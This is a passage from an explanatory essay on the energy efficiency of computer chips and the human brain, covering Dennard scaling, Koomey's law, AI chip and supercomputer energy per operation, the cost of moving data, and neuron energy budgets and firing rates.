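Pedram put the lowest useful supply voltage at two to three times the threshold voltage, because delays grow quickly below that. Engineers can lower the threshold as well, but then the transistor never turns off completely, and its leakage current grows tenfold for every 80 to 100 millivolts of reduction. Pedram concluded that the threshold should stay at about 0.3 volts, which implies a supply of at least 0.6 to 0.9 volts. Chips run at around 0.7 volts thirty years later.

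Small manufacturing differences between transistors also affect a circuit's speed more at low voltage. By Pedram's figures, a shift of 0.15 volts either way can change the circuit's delay threefold when the supply is 1 volt. Designers have to allow for the slowest transistors on the chip.

If speed didn't matter, chips could save energy by running at lower voltages than they do today. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites work that found that a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that voltage, the extra energy lost to leakage outweighs the saving in switching energy.

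Chip area is the other obstacle, because silicon is expensive. The parallel version of the Berkeley circuit needed 3.4 times as much of it. Ho and colleagues report that the H100, an NVIDIA GPU for AI, sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity to run it at full power cost about $3,000. Buying two H100s instead of one, and running them slowly enough to save 64 percent of the energy, would cost another $30,000 and save about $2,000 in electricity.

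So it makes sense to run AI chips fast, even though slower ones would do more work per joule. The case is weaker for a company that makes its own chips, because an H100 costs far less to manufacture than to buy. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of power is becoming comparable to that of manufacture.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version now known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. The H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion, an average of one doubling every two years.

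Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how smaller transistors could also be faster and more efficient. If engineers divide every length and the voltage *V* by the same factor, the capacitance *C* also falls by that factor, and the transistor switches sooner. The energy per switch, *CV*², falls by the cube of that factor. This rule became known as Dennard scaling.

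The table shows what happens when lengths shrink by a factor of 1.4, enough to fit twice as many transistors into the same area.

| After one shrink | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 |
| Power per area if the clock speed doesn't rise | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors running 40 percent faster, but gave off no more heat per square centimetre because the voltage fell as the transistors shrank. If the voltage had stayed the same, the smaller transistors and faster clock would have doubled the heat per square centimetre.

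Chips followed the rule only loosely. The standard supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the early 1990s, then fell to about 1 volt by the mid-2000s. That drop alone cut the energy per switch 25-fold, while the further drop to today's 0.7 volts has only halved it.

Leakage ended the trend, because Dennard scaling requires the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage, and a lower threshold increases leakage. In the 1970s leakage was negligible. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, it was about 0.01 percent of switching power when the smallest features on a chip were 1 micrometre across, and about 10 percent when they were 0.1 micrometres across. Forecasts from the early 2000s had leakage power exceeding switching power by the end of the decade.

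That didn't happen, partly because designers stopped lowering thresholds and partly because manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose control terminal wraps around the channel and shuts it off more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, leaky type would waste 520 watts when idle. The same number of the least leaky FinFETs they cite would waste about a hundredth of a watt. A real high-speed chip probably falls somewhere between, because transistors that leak less also tend to switch more slowly.

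### The stall in clock speeds

Heat was a serious problem well before Dennard scaling ended. Pedram wrote in 1996 that fast processors used 15 to 30 watts at 100 to 200 MHz, and extrapolated that a large chip at 500 MHz would use 300 watts. Falling voltages postponed the problem for some years. In its 2003 roadmap, the industry still expected clock speeds above 10 GHz by 2010.

Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and that same year Intel cancelled the chip's successor because the new design used too much power. The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts. Chips built for throughput have much lower clock speeds than the Pentium 4 did, such as 1.83 GHz for the H100.

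Smaller transistors still had lower capacitance, so designers could add more of them as long as the clock didn't speed up. They used the extra transistors to put more processors, called cores, on each chip. Ordinary desktop chips with two cores appeared in 2005. GPUs do even more work in parallel. Many of their arithmetic units share the same control circuits, which saves energy and space.

LineShine, the Chinese machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026, is an extreme example. Its LX2 processors run at 1.55 GHz and have 304 cores each (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*). The whole machine has 13.8 million cores, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers. Its clock runs at less than half the speed of a good desktop computer's from 2004, so its advantage on a large problem comes from doing many things at once.

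### Koomey's law

In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues collected figures for computers going back to ENIAC. They found that the number of computations per joule, at full load, had doubled every 1.57 years, which is an increase of about 80-fold per decade. The trend, now called Koomey's law, continued without a break as computers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

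Efficiency gains have slowed since. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of 1.5 years up to 2000 and, citing a later analysis by Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, 2.7 years after that. Doubling every 2.7 years gives a 13-fold gain per decade, compared with about 100-fold at the earlier rate. The slowdown is consistent with the end of Dennard scaling, since a transistor shrink that used to cut the energy per switch by 65 percent now cuts it by about 30 percent.

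For AI hardware, the trend depends on the kind of arithmetic counted. Ho and colleagues cite a study from the research group Epoch AI, where all three worked, that also found that energy efficiency doubled every 2.7 years for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic. In a later analysis of the leading AI chips, Epoch found a gain of about 40 percent a year, or a doubling every two years. Some of the faster growth comes from circuits specialised for multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), which makes up most of the computation in AI.

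### Energy per operation in 2026

Supercomputers give the longest record, since their owners have to run a standard test called Linpack to enter the rankings. Linpack solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Roadrunner's figure and the last two rows of the table are Linpack results for whole machines, but the Cray-1's figure is its theoretical peak.

| Machine | Year | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation |
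|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1945 | 5,000 additions | 150 kW | 30 J |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 115 kW | 7 × 10⁻⁴ J |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 MW | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ J |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 30 MW | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 42 MW | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ J |

The most efficient supercomputer, KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, is much smaller. It ranked first in the June 2026 edition of the Green500, TOP500's ranking by operations per joule. It performs 73.28 billion operations per joule, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation. That is two trillion times as many operations per joule as ENIAC performed eighty years earlier, or one doubling every two years.

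Progress on Linpack has almost stopped. The record in November 2024 was 72.7 billion operations per joule (TOP500, 2024), and it rose by less than 1 percent over the next nineteen months. But Linpack is now a poor guide to AI chips, because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which their designers care less and less about. NVIDIA's B200 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the older H100.

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less energy. In the simplest method, every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, so the work grows as the square of the number of bits. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, still work well with imprecise arithmetic and usually use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The table uses chipmakers' peak ratings.

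| Chip | Bits per number | Peak operations per second | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 (2026) | 64 | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 690 W | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
| H100 (2022) | 64 | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 700 W | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
| H100 | 16 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 700 W | 7 × 10⁻¹³ J |
| B200 (2024) | 16 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 4 × 10⁻¹³ J |
| B200 | 4 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ J |

The H100 is about fifteen times as efficient with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones, close to the factor of sixteen expected from the square rule. On the B200, however, going from 16 bits to 4 improves efficiency only fourfold, perhaps partly because moving bits takes energy in proportion to their number, not its square. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip, announced in January 2026, at 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for training with 4-bit numbers. That is almost four times the B200's figure, but Rubin draws considerably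 more power, so the gain per joule is smaller.

Whole supercomputers show the same effect. IT-Online reports that El Capitan ran 9.2 times faster on a version of the test that permits lower precision. LineShine, which has no GPUs, ran only 3.6 times faster.

**Peak and achieved rates.** The peak rate a maker gives for a chip assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle. LineShine's chips have a combined peak of 2.736 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the machine achieved 2.198 × 10¹⁸ on Linpack, a test that suits such machines well, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is 80 percent of the peak. Training a large AI model usually achieves a smaller share. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

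Some advertised ratings are also twice as high as those in the table because they are for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip.

**Chip and facility.** A chip also needs memory, a network and cooling. LineShine's roughly 45,000 LX2 chips would draw 31 megawatts at 690 watts each, but the whole machine draws 42 megawatts. This extra power and the gap between peak and achieved rates reduce efficiency from 87 billion operations per joule for the chip to 52 billion for the machine.

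A large modern data centre draws about 10 percent more power than its computers use, mostly for cooling, and an average one draws about 50 percent more.

An H100 at its 16-bit peak performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. If it runs at 40 percent of that peak in an efficient data centre, in a server that NVIDIA rates at 10.2 kilowatts for eight GPUs, it performs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Each operation then uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² joules, five times the figure calculated from the chip's specifications.

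### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

In a 2014 conference talk, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz presented a table of the energy used by chip operations, which chip designers still quote. His figures, for chips of about 2010, show that fetching a number from main memory took hundreds of times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Ho and colleagues give newer values. The table below gives both sets of values in picojoules (10⁻¹² joules), converted to apply to 16-bit numbers.

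| | Horowitz | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.15 |
| Reading a number from a small memory on the chip | 2.5 | |
| Reading a number from a large memory on the chip | 25 | |
| Sending a number across the chip | | 10 |
| Fetching a number from main memory | 325 to 650 | 80 |

Both arithmetic and memory became roughly five times more efficient between the two sets of figures, so the ratio between them hardly changed. A fetch from main memory still uses about as much energy as 500 operations.

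Handling instructions also takes energy. In Horowitz's figures, a general-purpose processor used about 70 picojoules to carry out a single addition instruction. Nearly all of that energy went to fetching and decoding the instruction and managing the work, while the addition itself used less than one picojoule. An AI chip avoids most of this overhead by having one instruction start thousands of operations.

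Moving data uses a lot of energy because wires have capacitance, about 2 × 10⁻¹² farads per centimetre. Sending one bit a centimetre at 0.7 volts therefore takes ½*CV*², or about half a picojoule. Smaller transistors don't reduce this, because a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly depends on its thickness. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Chips now contain kilometres of wire, which probably use more energy than the transistors do.

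The remedy is to use each number many times once it has arrived. Multiplying two large matrices is ideal because each number is used in many multiplications. Chips reach their rated efficiency on this kind of work.

A language model writing a reply for one person is close to the worst case for energy per operation. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip fetches nearly every number in the model and uses each one for only one multiplication and one addition. At 80 picojoules per fetch, fetching takes 40 picojoules per operation, more than 250 times the energy of the arithmetic. If the chip serves 250 people at once, it can use each fetched number for all of them, and the energy per operation falls to about 0.3 picojoules, including the arithmetic.

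Running many conversations side by side therefore uses far less energy per word than running one alone, but the model still has to generate each reply one token at a time.

### How much efficiency CMOS has left

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the best efficiency that CMOS chips could ever reach. They added up the two main uses of energy:

energy per operation = (energy per transistor switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × *V*²)

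The team gave each quantity a range of plausible limits, then drew many random combinations from those ranges.

| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistor switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire, per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
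| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest switching energy is about ten times the Landauer bound, because a transistor operating closer to the bound would make too many errors. The minimum of 30 switches comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any time. Real chips need many more transistors. The H100 has 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, and Ho and colleagues estimate that even the part devoted to such operations is about ten times larger than a minimal multiplier.

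"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. The paper assumes that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes the limit 2.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers, about 200 times the H100's peak efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, a 200-fold gain would take until about 2040 or 2045.

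The B200 has already achieved some of that gain. It is about 130 times below the central estimate with 16-bit numbers and more than 500 times below it with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit gap is larger because real chips have gained less from low precision than the square rule predicts. The remaining gain therefore depends on the precision used, and any single figure for it is only approximate.

The 200-fold gain may be optimistic. The estimate compares the power of a complete H100 with a model that includes the short wires inside an arithmetic unit but omits the long ones to memory. The model also has no term for speed. A chip running at 0.1 or 0.2 volts would use much less energy than today's chips but would also be much slower, so some of the estimated gain may be available only to slow, highly parallel machines.

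The industry's forecasts are far more modest. In the 2022 roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, transistor spacing is forecast to shrink only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037, and voltage to fall only to 0.6 volts. Together these changes would cut the energy lost in short wires by a factor of about 1.7. Most of a 200-fold gain would have to come from much smaller transistors, much lower voltages or far leaner designs than anyone has planned.

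However, the estimate covers only current CMOS designs. It excludes reversible circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotube wires and designs that compute inside memory, which would directly address the energy used to move data. Earlier estimates of limits are also a reason for caution. In 2005, Frank put the maximum for the technology of the day at about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. KAIROS now achieves seven times that efficiency, though it uses transistors that did not exist in 2005.

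## How the brain spends its 20 watts, and why it is slow

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Per gram, it uses ten times as much energy as muscle, according to Balasubramanian's *Brain power* (2021). Like a chip, it uses much of this energy to move electric charge. A chip moves electrons along metal wires, while a brain moves ions (charged atoms, mainly sodium and potassium) through its cell membranes and then has to pump them back.

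### Why published figures range from 10 to 20 watts

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults, which is about the weight of a sugar cube every 50 minutes. Burning that much glucose releases 20 joules a second, which is where the usual figure of 20 watts comes from.

Cells use glucose to make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), the small molecule that powers most of what a cell does, and lose roughly half the energy as heat in the process. Each molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP, each of which releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The same 77 milligrams therefore supplies only about 11 watts in the form of ATP. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) measures the brain's energy use in ATP and gives a figure of 9.6 watts.

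Estimates of glucose use vary too. An audit by William Levy and Victoria Calvert of the University of Virginia started from 17 watts of glucose, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12 watts as the total. A figure near 20 watts is fairer for comparisons with computers because it includes the energy lost in making ATP, just as a data centre's electricity meter includes the energy its power supplies waste.

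### What the ion pumps have to undo

A neuron is like a leaky battery. Proteins in its membrane pump three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in for each ATP molecule they use. This keeps the inside at about -70 millivolts relative to the outside, a voltage called the resting potential. Ions constantly leak back, so the pumps keep working even when the neuron isn't firing.

During a spike, sodium channels open and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage by about 100 millivolts. Then potassium flows out and the voltage falls. The ions flow by themselves, and the neuron uses energy afterwards, when its pumps move them back.

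David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published the first detailed energy budget for these processes in 2001. It covers the grey matter of rodents, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. To calculate the energy used by a spike, they first multiplied the neuron's capacitance by the voltage to get the charge. An average rat neuron has 4 centimetres of axon in the grey matter, 0.3 micrometres thick. Charging the axon, the cell body and the dendrites (the branches that receive signals) takes at least 2.9 × 10⁸ sodium ions per spike. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four, because the sodium and potassium currents overlap and partly cancel out. The cell uses one ATP molecule to pump out three sodium ions, so they then divided by three to get 3.8 × 10⁸ ATP molecules per spike.

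When the spike reaches a synapse, it may release a packet of about 4,000 molecules of glutamate, a chemical that opens channels in the next cell. More ions then flow into that cell, which has to pump them out. Attwell and Laughlin estimate that each packet uses a total of 164,000 ATP, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, with 84 percent going to pumping out those ions.

Lennie adapted the budget to human neurons, which each have about 10 centimetres of axon in the grey matter and 17,500 synapses. He assumed that half the synapses release a packet when a spike arrives. On that assumption, one spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, including its effects on other cells. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) uses rounded values of 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike and 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synaptic event.

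The rest of the energy goes to upkeep. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal scaffolding used 25 and 22 percent of the oxygen, making fats used 18 percent, and making proteins used surprisingly little.

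The table compares three budgets. The last is a later revision by Clare Howarth and colleagues, as summarised in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026).

| | Attwell and Laughlin, rodent | Lennie, human | Howarth and colleagues, rodent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spikes per second | 4 (assumed) | 0.16 (calculated) | 4 (assumed) |
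| Upkeep | 25% | 49% | 40%, including resting potentials |
| Resting potentials | 10% | 38% | |
| Spikes | 35% | 5% | 16% |
| Synapses | 30% | 8% | 44% |

Most of the difference between the rodent and human columns comes from the firing rate. At four spikes a second, signalling uses most of the energy, while at 0.16 upkeep does. The upkeep share is also uncertain. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites measurements that put everything other than signalling at only about a fifth of the total.

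Howarth and colleagues' figure for spikes is lower because the factor of four is too high for mammals. It came from the squid, whose sodium and potassium currents overlap a lot. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, puts the sodium that enters during a spike at only 25 percent above the minimum. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives the revised estimate as 1.2 × 10⁸ ATP per spike, less than a third of the original. So synapses, rather than spikes, probably use the most energy in signalling.

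### One spike every six seconds

Lennie wanted to know how many spikes the human cortex can afford. The cortex weighs about 475 grams and makes 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. Drugs that stop the ion pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps get 1.7 × 10²¹ of these. Resting potentials take 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes and their effects. The cortex has 19 billion neurons, and the pumps use 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, so the average rate is

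3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) = 0.16 spikes per second

That is one spike every six seconds, from cells of which some can fire hundreds of times a second.

The result is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps used 40 percent of the energy instead of 50, the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and if they used 60 percent, it would rise to 0.30. When Lennie chose values for several quantities that all favoured more spikes, he still got only 0.94 per second. Lowering the energy used by the spike itself to 25 percent above the minimum, with his other figures unchanged, gives about 0.23.

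A separate calculation also points to a low rate. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of primate cortex by its number of synapses and gets 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second, enough for one or two packets of glutamate. So even if the cortex spent all its energy on synaptic transmission, the average synapse could pass on only one or two signals a second.

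The rate the Churchlands assumed, with every synapse active 100 times a second, is therefore far too high. By Lennie's figures, the cortex would use about 79 times as much energy as it does now if its neurons averaged 100 spikes a second. At 1.8 spikes a second it would use more than the whole brain does now, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body.

A low average still allows a few neurons to be very active. In monkeys, neurons involved in a task can briefly fire at up to 100 spikes a second. If ten spikes in a fifth of a second count as a strong signal, the human cortex has enough energy for one neuron in 312 to signal strongly, provided the others stay silent. The share is larger in active areas. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 percent when someone goes from darkness to watching a flickering pattern. Lennie estimates from this rise that between 1 in 63 and 1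 in 25 of the neurons there are active at once.

A few active neurons can represent many situations. Attwell and Laughlin describe a brain that must distinguish 100 situations. Suppose a silent neuron uses one unit of energy and an active one uses two. With one neuron for each situation, the brain needs 100 neurons, one of them active, and uses 101 units. If each situation is instead represented by two active neurons, the brain needs 15 neurons, which form 105 different pairs, and uses 17 units.

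As active neurons fire faster, each one uses more energy, and the ideal share of active neurons shrinks. Lennie estimates that share at about 3 percent for human neurons firing strongly. At that level, the brain's energy supply could support activity in less than a tenth of the cortex at a time. Lennie suggests this may be part of why people need attention, since the brain has to direct a fixed energy supply to the areas that need it most.

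### Sending signals costs more than combining them

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divide the energy between computation and communication. They treat each neuron as an estimator that takes in signals from thousands of synapses and encodes a guess about their cause in the timing of its spikes. Computation is turning the inputs into that output, and communication is carrying the output unchanged to other neurons, which includes sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter at synapses. Balasubramanian's example of communication is the optic nerve, which carries visual information from the eye to the brain without altering it.

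Their audit converts the 17 watts of glucose into ATP and divides it by region. The cortex's grey matter gets 3.09 watts, and the white matter, made of bundles of long axons, gets 1.85. They then estimated how much power each process uses. In the 2020 version, computation in the cortex used 0.2 watts and long-distance communication used more than 20 times as much. In the version published in 2021, computation used 0.1 watts and communication used 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

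The factor of 35 is much less certain than it looks. In Howarth and colleagues' budget, synaptic transmission takes 44 percent of the energy, and most of that probably goes to pumping out ions in the receiving cell, which Levy and Calvert count as computation. If human grey matter divided its 3.09 watts the same way, computation would use more than a watt and communication only about twice as much. That budget assumes four spikes a second, which is probably too high for people. But the current at a synapse is also poorly known, since Attwell and Laughlin found published values for cortical neurons that differed by more than a factor of ten. Communication uses more energy than computation under both estimates, as it does in chips.

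### Faster neurons use more energy

The conduction speed of an axon without myelin rises only as the square root of its diameter. The energy each spike uses per centimetre is proportional to the area of the membrane, and so to the diameter. To carry spikes twice as fast, an axon has to be four times as thick and use four times as much energy per spike. Energy per spike rises as the square of the speed, as energy per operation does in a chip whose voltage rises with its clock frequency.

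Evolution could also have made spikes faster by adding sodium channels. In *Metabolic Energy Cost of Action Potential Velocity*, Crotty, Sangrey and Levy (2006) simulated the squid's giant axon to find which combination of thickness and number of channels uses the least energy. The real axon is about half a millimetre thick and carries spikes at 21 metres per second. They varied the simulated axon's thickness and adjusted the number of channels each time to keep the speed the same.

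An axon 0.41 millimetres thick needed the least energy for the rising part of the spike, 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ joules per centimetre. The real axon is 0.48 millimetres thick and uses only about 10 percent more. Thicker axons have more membrane to charge, while extra channels add capacitance. The whole spike used 1.26 × 10⁻⁸ joules per centimetre, two-thirds of it on sodium and potassium currents that cancelled each other.

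All the axons in this comparison had the same speed, so it doesn't show how much more energy a faster spike takes. Crotty and colleagues, citing earlier work by Sangrey and Levy, state that a faster spike takes more energy however the axon achieves the extra speed.

Myelin lets some axons carry spikes faster and with less energy, because a myelinated axon has few ion channels along its length and fewer ions leak through. White matter makes up about half the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter, according to *Making BREAD*. But an axon can't form synapses where myelin covers it, so axons that connect to thousands of neighbouring cells have to stay unmyelinated. These axons fill much of the grey matter.

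The most direct measurements come from flies' eyes. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from the same type of light-sensing cell in two small species of fruit fly and two larger, faster-flying species, a blowfly and a flesh fly. They showed each cell the same flickering light many times and averaged the responses to separate the signal from the noise, which gave the number of bits per second the cell transmitted. They used the cell's voltage and electrical resistance to calculate how many ions flowed through its membrane and how much ATP its pumps used to return them.

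In bright light, a cell from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* transmitted about 200 bits a second and one from the flesh fly about 1,100. Cells from large flies such as the flesh fly used up to 25 times as much energy as the fruit fly's to transmit less than six times as much information, so each bit took roughly four times as much energy.

Within any one cell, however, the energy used per bit falls as the cell transmits more. Each cell uses about a fifth of its maximum energy even in complete darkness, and in brighter light this baseline is spread over more bits. From dim light to bright, the energy per bit fell about threefold in *Drosophila melanogaster* and tenfold in the two large flies. The baseline is much higher in cells built for speed. Niven and colleagues found that the large flies' cells used about 20 times as much ATP in the dark as the fruit fly's.

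The extra energy use comes from the membrane. A cell's voltage can change only as fast as charge can flow in and out. More open channels let the voltage change faster, but they also let more ions leak through, and the pumps have to use energy to move those ions back.

A motion-sensing neuron deeper in the fly's visual system shows a similar pattern. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* reports that this neuron carried 20 percent more information in the blowfly than in the flesh fly, but fired about 45 percent more often.

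Temperature is an exception. In *Metabolic efficiency with fast spiking in the squid axon*, Moujahid and d'Anjou (2012) found that a simulated squid axon fired faster and used energy more efficiently when it was warmer. Warmth makes the channels open and close faster, so the opposing currents probably overlap less. Mammals already get this benefit by keeping their brains at 37°C.

### Why neurons are slow

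Energy limits the brain's throughput more clearly than its latency. With unlimited glucose, the cortex could produce far more spikes each second, but each one would still last about a millisecond.

Chemistry sets that limit. A neuron signals using proteins that change shape and molecules that drift across the gap between cells, and these processes take between a tenth of a millisecond and a few milliseconds. *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics* (2010) suggests that evolution selected among ion channels partly for energy efficiency, so some of the slowness may itself save energy. But no known ion channel would let a neuron fire a million times a second, however much energy the neuron had.

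The space that wiring takes up limits how quickly signals can cross the brain. Thicker axons need a bigger brain, which in turn needs longer axons. If a fixed number of axons filled the whole brain, their volume would be proportional to length × diameter² and the brain's volume to length³, so length would have to grow in proportion to diameter. In myelinated axons, signal speed is also roughly proportional to diameter. Doubling their diameter would therefore double both the speed of signals and the distance they travel, and they would arrive no sooner. In axons without myelin, speed rises only as the square root of diameter, so signals would arrive later.

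Axons fill only part of the brain, so the real effect is weaker. The calculation still suggests why a brain gains more from thickening a few important axons than from thickening all of them. It also fits the measurements by Romero-Santiago and colleagues, who found many slow connections and a few fast ones in patients. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* also concludes that brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy.

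Cooling seems less important, and does little to explain why the human brain uses only 20 watts. Sandberg describes it as relatively tight because blood is already at body temperature when it reaches the brain, but at his figure of 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute, 20 watts warms the blood by only 0.3 to 0.4°C. A 40-watt brain would warm it by less than one degree, even if the flow stayed the same. At 200 watts the increase would be three or four degrees, as in a dangerous fever. Muscle also copes with more heat. Attwell and Laughlin note that rodent grey matter spends about as much energy per gram on signalling as a marathon runner's leg muscles use, and that muscle can sustain four times that rate.

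The need for food is a better explanation. An animal whose brain used another 20 watts would have to find about 400 extra kilocalories every day, whether or not it needed to think faster. A child's brain already uses nearly half of the body's energy.

Evolution also had a limited choice of materials. Sandberg points out that a brain has to be made of living cells and an organism has to build itself from the inside. Metal wires would carry signals millions of times faster than axons, but no animal has evolved them. Natural selection presumably didn't favour much faster thinking either, since muscles take tens of milliseconds to respond.

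Chemistry and materials best explain why neurons are a million times slower than transistors, while energy best explains why most neurons are silent most of the time. The chemical and material limits on neurons don't apply to electronics. Energy still matters for machines because every operation uses energy, but their supply isn't limited to what an animal can get from food.

### A hundred steps in half a second

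In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made an argument similar to Kurzweil's example of the baseball fielder. People can recognise a face or understand a word in about half a second. A neuron needs roughly 5 milliseconds to combine its inputs, fire and pass the signal on, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in sequence.

This rules out many methods that suit a computer. A program can find a face in a list of 10,000 faces by checking them one at a time, but a brain that worked this way would need at least 50 seconds. The brain has to compare the face with all the faces it knows more or less at once. Feldman and Ballard used the limit to argue for models of the mind made of many simple units working in parallel, an approach that led to today's neural networks.

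Each neuron also carries very little information per step. Even a neuron firing at 100 spikes a second usually produces either one spike or none in 5 milliseconds, so any precision has to come from many neurons together. The brain has plenty of neurons for this, since even one cortical neuron in 312 amounts to 60 million.

The limit of 100 steps applies only to quick tasks. Someone who thinks about a chess move for ten minutes has time for about 120,000 sequential steps. A 1 GHz processor completes that many clock cycles in about a tenth of a millisecond, less time than a single spike takes.

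## Operations per joule: the brain against today's hardware

Researchers can calculate a chip's computing rate from its number of arithmetic units and its clock speed, but they have to infer the brain's rate from its energy use, anatomy or abilities. Estimates of the brain's rate differ by many orders of magnitude, and whether brains or chips do more operations per joule depends mostly on which estimate is right.

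### Merkle's estimate from the energy of a nerve signal

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) divided the brain's power by the energy of one basic operation, which he took to be a spike travelling one millimetre along a myelinated axon. Myelin has a gap, called a node of Ranvier, about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap.

Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. Merkle put the capacitance of one gap and the sheathed stretch beside it at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and the change in voltage at 0.11 volts:

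½*CV*² = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

He assumed that 10 watts of the brain's power goes to useful signalling, which pays for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time a signal travels roughly 100 millimetres and can pass at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so he counted each jump as one synaptic operation.

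This conversion is loose, because by Lennie's figures a human cortical neuron has about 175 synapses per millimetre of axon in the grey matter. But Merkle also left out the energy that synapses use, and the two errors roughly cancel. Lennie's 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike comes to about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synapse, only twice Merkle's figure. The 10 watts is harder to defend, because spikes and synapses use 13 percent of the energy in Lennie's budget, and 13 percent of the brain's 11 watts of ATP would power only about 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second.

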